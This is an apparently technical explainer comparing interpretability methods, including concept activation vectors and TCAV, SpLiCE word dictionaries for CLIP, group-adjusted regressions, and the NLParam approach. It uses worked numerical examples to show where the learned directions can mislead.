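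Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of speakers from western states are Republican, and that speakers of both parties there mention parks in 20 per cent of their speeches. In eastern states, 40 per cent of speakers are Republican, and both parties mention parks in 2 per cent of their speeches. If each region gives half the speeches, Republicans give 67 per cent of the speeches that mention parks and 53 per cent of the others, even though the parties mention parks equally often within each region.

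Xu and colleagues remove such differences by subtracting averages within each group. If text i belongs to group g, its activation on a neuron becomes zᵢ minus the average activation in g, and its label becomes yᵢ minus the average label in g. They then fit the lasso to these adjusted values. In the example, this removes the link between parks and party. They also give texts from small groups more weight, so that a large group doesn't dominate the fit. This method kept an F1 of 0.53 in the test with scarce social-policy bills.

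Subtracting averages fails when a difference runs in opposite directions in different groups. In another test, one set of bills contained five of the ten chosen topics before 2011 and the other five afterwards, so the overall differences cancelled out. Adding the product of each activation and the time period to the regression gives every neuron a separate effect in each period. This raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.58. On the scarce bills, the regression with these products did no better than the ordinary lasso. The products at least double the number of columns, and most of the new entries are zero.

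Experts rated the helpfulness of hypotheses from two datasets, congressional speeches and transcripts of maths lessons. Hypotheses that only the group-based method found averaged 3.10 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for those that only the ordinary lasso found. Each average comes from two experts per dataset and five hypotheses, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

These adjustments are easy with a fixed dictionary because only the regression changes, but they should also be possible with optimised directions. In NLParam's classification model, a user could add the group as an input alongside the predicates, and the gradient would then move each direction towards whatever the group doesn't explain.

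### Dictionaries made of words

An autoencoder's directions still need descriptions, and a bad description can make a good neuron useless. Building the dictionary from word embeddings can avoid this problem, because each direction already has a name. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) does this for CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions. Its dictionary contains 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases common in image captions.

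SpLiCE trains nothing. For an image with embedding z, it finds the weights w that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ ‖w‖₁, with no weight below zero,

where the columns of C are the embeddings of the 15,000 words and phrases. The penalty leaves 5 to 20 of them with non-zero weights. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" means nothing to a reader, and because even true opposites such as day and night don't point in opposite directions in CLIP. They also subtract the average image embedding from the images and the average phrase embedding from the dictionary, since the two kinds of embedding occupy different parts of the space.

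Classifiers using the rebuilt embeddings were nearly as accurate as those using the originals. But the rebuilt embeddings were not very close to the originals, and often no closer than embeddings rebuilt from a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly meaningless noise, which fits the classification results but would be hard to prove.

The words can expose problems in a dataset. In CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". At least 70 of the 600 images in that class showed women who were partly undressed or wearing bikinis or underwear.

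*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts this fixed dictionary with the one in *Discover-then-Name*, where directions are learned first and named afterwards. A learned direction can represent something that nobody thought to list. The directions in a fixed dictionary always have the right names, but two words are often too few to describe a concept. Many ImageNet classes are species and breeds, such as "red-breasted merganser", and accuracy rose considerably when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the list. A predicate such as "criticizes tax breaks or advantages for the wealthy" would be even less likely to appear on a list written in advance.

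The same calculation could help when an optimised direction blends several concepts. Given a list of phrases embedded by the same model, it would express the direction as a weighted sum of a few of them. A direction for low restaurant ratings might combine "rude staff" and "food poisoning", and the language model that writes the predicates could use both phrases as starting points.

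## How does the method compare with concept activation vectors?

To use a concept activation vector (CAV), an analyst picks a concept, such as stripes, finds a direction that represents it inside a neural network, and measures whether moving in that direction changes the network's output. NLParam and dictionary learning instead find a direction first and name it afterwards. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CAV method for image classifiers, and other researchers have since applied it to text and speech.

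### From examples to a score

Suppose we want to know whether a network's score for "zebra" depends on stripes.

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 pictures of a concept.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that a chosen layer passes on. Each picture becomes a vector a.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The CAV is the unit vector v at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
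4. For each zebra picture, compute how fast the zebra score h rises as the activations move along v. This is the directional derivative, S = ∇h(a) · v.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. This share is the TCAV score, short for "testing with CAVs".

If the gradient at one picture is (2, −1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the picture counts as positive. A TCAV score near 1 means stripes raise the zebra score for nearly every zebra picture, and a score near 0.5 means they have no consistent effect. The TCAV score uses only the sign of S, so a score of 1 can come from a strong or very weak dependence.

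Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. The test removed a result in which dots seemed to matter for recognising zebras. But with 500 runs, even an average of 0.52 could pass, so a concept with a small but consistent effect may be kept.

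They also checked the TCAV scores on networks whose behaviour they could partly verify. They wrote a caption into each picture of a zebra, a cab or a cucumber and trained four networks, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relies on captions should do badly. The results suggested that all four networks identified cabs mainly from the picture. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern.

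Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, conveyed much less. Fifty people used such maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They weren't asked to interpret TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better with those.

### Two different derivatives

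CAVs help an analyst find out whether a given network is sensitive to a given concept, while NLParam helps find a concept that would lower a given loss. TCAV keeps the direction fixed and differentiates the network's output with respect to the activations. NLParam instead differentiates a loss on the data with respect to the direction, with the embeddings fixed.

NLParam's results therefore describe a dataset, for example that people preferred one chatbot's answers to technical questions, whereas a TCAV score describes a network. The network may not use a real pattern in its data, or may rely on an accidental one. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) makes a similar distinction between its own tool, which is for exploring a classifier's predictions and errors, and HypotheSAEs, which explains a labelled dataset.

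The two methods can have almost identical fitting steps. If NLParam's classification model has only one direction and its labels mark which texts contain a concept, optimising that direction amounts to fitting a logistic regression. The result is a concept activation vector (CAV) in the text-embedding space.

A TCAV score would be useless in that model because the model's class scores are linear in the embedding. The gradient would be the same for every text, so the share of positive derivatives would be either 0 or 1. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) avoids the final layers of image networks for the same reason.

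### Why the best separator can point away from the concept

A linear classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates two groups, which may differ from the direction in which the concept varies. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, and adding the concept raises the first by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, so the concept direction is (1, 0). Both coordinates also vary for unrelated reasons, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

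The second coordinate indicates how much of the first is due to the unrelated variation, although it contains no information about the concept on its own. Subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first therefore cuts the variance from 1 to 0.36. For two normally distributed groups with the same covariance matrix Σ and a difference δ between their means, the best separating direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. Here that is (1, −0.8), or (0.78, −0.62) at length 1, which is 39 degrees from the concept direction. If the groups are equally large, a threshold along this direction classifies 95 per cent of examples correctly, compared with 84 per cent along (1, 0).

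The tilt helps a classifier but can make a directional derivative misleading. If a network's class score rises only with the second coordinate, its gradient is (0, 1). Adding the concept doesn't change the score, so the derivative along (1, 0) is zero. But the derivative along the separating direction is −0.62 for every input, so the TCAV score would be 0, wrongly suggesting that the concept counts against the class. The significance test wouldn't detect this error, because every run would produce roughly the same tilted direction.

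Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, solve this by reversing the regression. Instead of predicting the concept label t from the activations, they predict each activation from the label, which gives

v = cov(a, t) / var(t).

With yes/no labels, this pattern-based CAV points from the mean of the examples without the concept to the mean of the examples with it. In the example above, it is (1, 0).

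They compared pattern-based CAVs with ordinary CAVs on images to which they could add a concept, such as a timestamp on pictures of skin lesions. The true concept direction is the change in the activations when the timestamp is added. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than ordinary CAVs, although the ordinary ones separated the examples better.

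Precise directions also helped when Pahde and colleagues retrained networks to stop using the timestamp as a shortcut. On pictures that all had a timestamp, one network's accuracy rose from 54 to 73 per cent with the pattern-based CAV, and to at most 60 per cent with ordinary ones. But the pattern-based CAV also lowered the network's accuracy on clean pictures from 84 to 76 per cent, more than any ordinary CAV did. Pahde and colleagues recommend ordinary CAVs for detecting whether a concept is present.

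The difference of means also has a weakness, because it includes anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. If the pictures chosen to illustrate the concept also happen to be 1 higher on the second coordinate, the difference of means is (2, 1), which is 27 degrees from the concept direction. The separating direction is also off by 27 degrees, but on the other side, so both methods depend on well-chosen examples.

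### Which relaxed losses have the same problem?

The same applies fully to NLParam's classification loss, because it is a logistic regression loss. If the two groups in the example were classes of texts, the optimised direction would be (0.78, −0.62).

For clustering, the tilt depends on the weight. While the weight is small, the gradient of Zhong and colleagues' clustering loss moves a direction along the difference between the mean embeddings of the cluster and the corpus, as in a pattern-based CAV. At larger weights, the gradient also reflects correlations within the corpus. The table shows the best direction for a normally distributed corpus with the same variances and correlation as before, and a cluster whose mean is 1 higher than the corpus's on the first coordinate.

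| Weight | Angle from the concept direction |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 19° |
| 1 | 27° |
| 3.6 | 39° |
| Very large | 45° |

At very large weights, the direction is the one along which the corpus varies least. The weights in the table aren't comparable with those for real embeddings, whose entries are much smaller. An embedding of length 1 with 768 entries has a typical entry of about 0.036, so a weight of 10 for that embedding corresponds to 0.36 in the table, or a tilt of about 15 degrees. This conversion is rough because real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others.

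The time-series loss falls between these two cases. Tilting the direction narrows the spread of dot products, so the weights must be larger, but the loss penalises large changes in the weights. The direction therefore tilts almost fully when the penalty is weak and stays closer to the concept as the penalty increases.

A tilt does less harm in NLParam than in TCAV, because NLParam uses the direction only to rank texts. In the two-coordinate example with equal groups, the concept's denotation correlates at 0.86 with the dot products along the tilted direction, compared with 0.71 along (1, 0), so the tilt makes the right predicate easier to recognise. The second coordinate has a correlation of exactly zero with the tilted dot products, so a predicate describing it would rank low. Naming the direction after the nearest phrase lacks this protection, because the direction has a cosine of −0.62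 with the second coordinate's axis.

Refinement can reintroduce the problem when one predicate already captures the first coordinate. A new direction may then partly measure the second coordinate, because subtracting that coordinate improves the prediction. In a model that identifies complaints, refinement might produce "is a long review" with a negative weight, even though complaints are no shorter than other reviews. An analyst can check for this by reporting each predicate's weight alongside how often it is true in each class.

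### How stable are CAVs?

A CAV belongs to one layer, and results can differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two CAVs in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a periodic one, which is unusual. They measure agreement by how many layers have scores on the same side of the score for random CAVs. The measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly.

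The score averaged 0.84 on a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes and 0.87 on a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Most conclusions therefore don't depend on the layer, but 23 per cent of the synthetic cases and 14 per cent of the ImageNet ones scored 0.5 or less. For one class of shapes, the concept "cross" appeared to count in favour of the class in one layer and against it in the next.

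NLParam requires choosing an embedding model instead of a layer. This choice plays a similar role to the choice of layer and affected some of NLParam's benchmark results.

Concepts can also become entangled. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on images of shapes in which only triangles could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" then became more similar, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it probably wasn't using colour, and the high score most likely came from the overlap between the CAVs.

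The same thing can happen in a text-embedding space. If nearly all the articles about Japan in a corpus are about sports, an optimised direction may mix the two topics. A language model can still apply "is about Japan" and "is about sports" separately to each text, so the ranking can distinguish them as long as some articles satisfy only one. If the two always occur together, the corpus provides no evidence for choosing between them.

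The choice of negative examples also matters. For concepts that doctors use to diagnose skin cancer, classifiers trained with random negatives were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Using pictures labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 per cent. But the CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels then resembled each other more than they resembled most other CAVs, probably because they shared a negative set. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither kind of negative gave meaningful TCAV scores.

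Even with a fixed layer and concept, a user might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Experiments on images, tables and text supported this result, including tests on film reviews with two language models. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows, because the score counts only the signs of the inputs' derivatives, and a slight change in the CAV can flip the sign of a derivative that is close to zero.

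Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging the scores of several runs with a modest N. For a stable direction, they recommend one run with a large N and the difference of means, which was the most stable method for a given amount of computation. *ConEx* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, also uses the difference of means because it is robust.

This analysis treats the concept examples as fixed, so it doesn't cover the error from choosing one set of striped pictures over another. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats both sets as random samples, which is more realistic when there are few concept examples.

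Some recent work still fits CAVs with a linear classifier. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) does this for models that grade the speech of language learners. It compares the CAVs with the gradient of the predicted grade, so a tilted CAV could make a grader look biased when it isn't, or hide a real bias.

### From words to a direction

Discretisation turns a direction into words, whereas *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) starts from a description and trains a CAV to match it. The method is meant for concepts with few example pictures and uses CLIP, which can compare any picture with any phrase.

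First, CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the description and each of about 1,000 pictures. The network under study then processes the same pictures, giving each one a feature vector f(x). Gradient descent adjusts the CAV v to minimise

average of (cos(v, f(x)) − cos(description, x))²,

where the second cosine comes from CLIP. The pictures connect two networks whose vectors can't be compared directly.

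This didn't work well at first, because CLIP's similarities have a different mean and spread from those in the other network. Huang and colleagues corrected for this and made two further changes. They tested each version on 468 visual concepts, with only ten positive and ten negative pictures per concept. The table shows how accurately the CAVs for one network, ResNet-18, detected the concepts in new pictures. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

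| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CAV | 68.9% |
| With guidance from CLIP | 67.2% |
| Also matching the mean and spread | 74.9% |
| Also averaging several wordings of the description | 76.4% |
| Also giving more weight to the more reliable pictures | 77.5% |

NLParam doesn't need the correction that helped most here. It compares predicates with directions by Pearson correlation, which ignores differences in mean and spread.

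A similar procedure would work for text, with a language model's yes/no answers in place of CLIP's similarities. The regression that Oda and colleagues use to predict such answers from embeddings is already close to this. The procedure could also help diagnose NLParam's failures. If even the best direction for a known predicate matches its denotation poorly, the problem is in the embedding model. If a good direction exists but NLParam didn't find it, the problem is in the optimisation.

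CAV-like directions can also measure concepts in text, similar to how NLParam uses a relaxed predicate. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) does this for environmental, social and governance topics using a language model's activations, but the concept is still chosen in advance.

### What each method could borrow

NLParam would benefit from a test against random directions. An ordinary significance test is too easy to pass, because with 2,048 texts the correlation between an unrelated predicate and a direction would rarely exceed 0.07 by chance, and almost any plausible candidate would exceed that. Random directions are a harder comparison, because even a random direction ranks texts partly by topic, and a language model can often find a predicate that fits. If the best predicate for the optimised direction has no higher correlation than those found for random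 directions, there is little reason to trust its wording.

The test needn't take much computation. Discretising 20 random directions with nine candidates each, and checking each candidate on 200 texts, would take 36,000 language-model calls. An analyst could also test whether the pattern in the data is real by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole method, much as Zhong and colleagues shuffled the order of their time series.

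CAV users could adopt discretisation to check their labels. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO" and found pinstripes at the top, which suggests that the CAV partly represents business clothing. A language model could do this check routinely by describing the sorted examples without access to the CAV's name. It would need varied examples, since red triangles alone can't show whether a CAV represents the colour or the shape.

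NLParam could also supply concepts for TCAV to test. As Kerrigan and colleagues point out, TCAV can examine only concepts that somebody has thought of. An analyst could run NLParam with a text classifier's predictions as the labels and get predicates that describe the texts in each predicted class. The language model's yes/no answers would then provide the positive and negative examples for a CAV. The CAV test is necessary because a predicate can match a classifier's output without influencing it. For example, when captions always agree with pictures, both predict the network's answer equally well, so an analyst can't tell from correlations which one the network uses.
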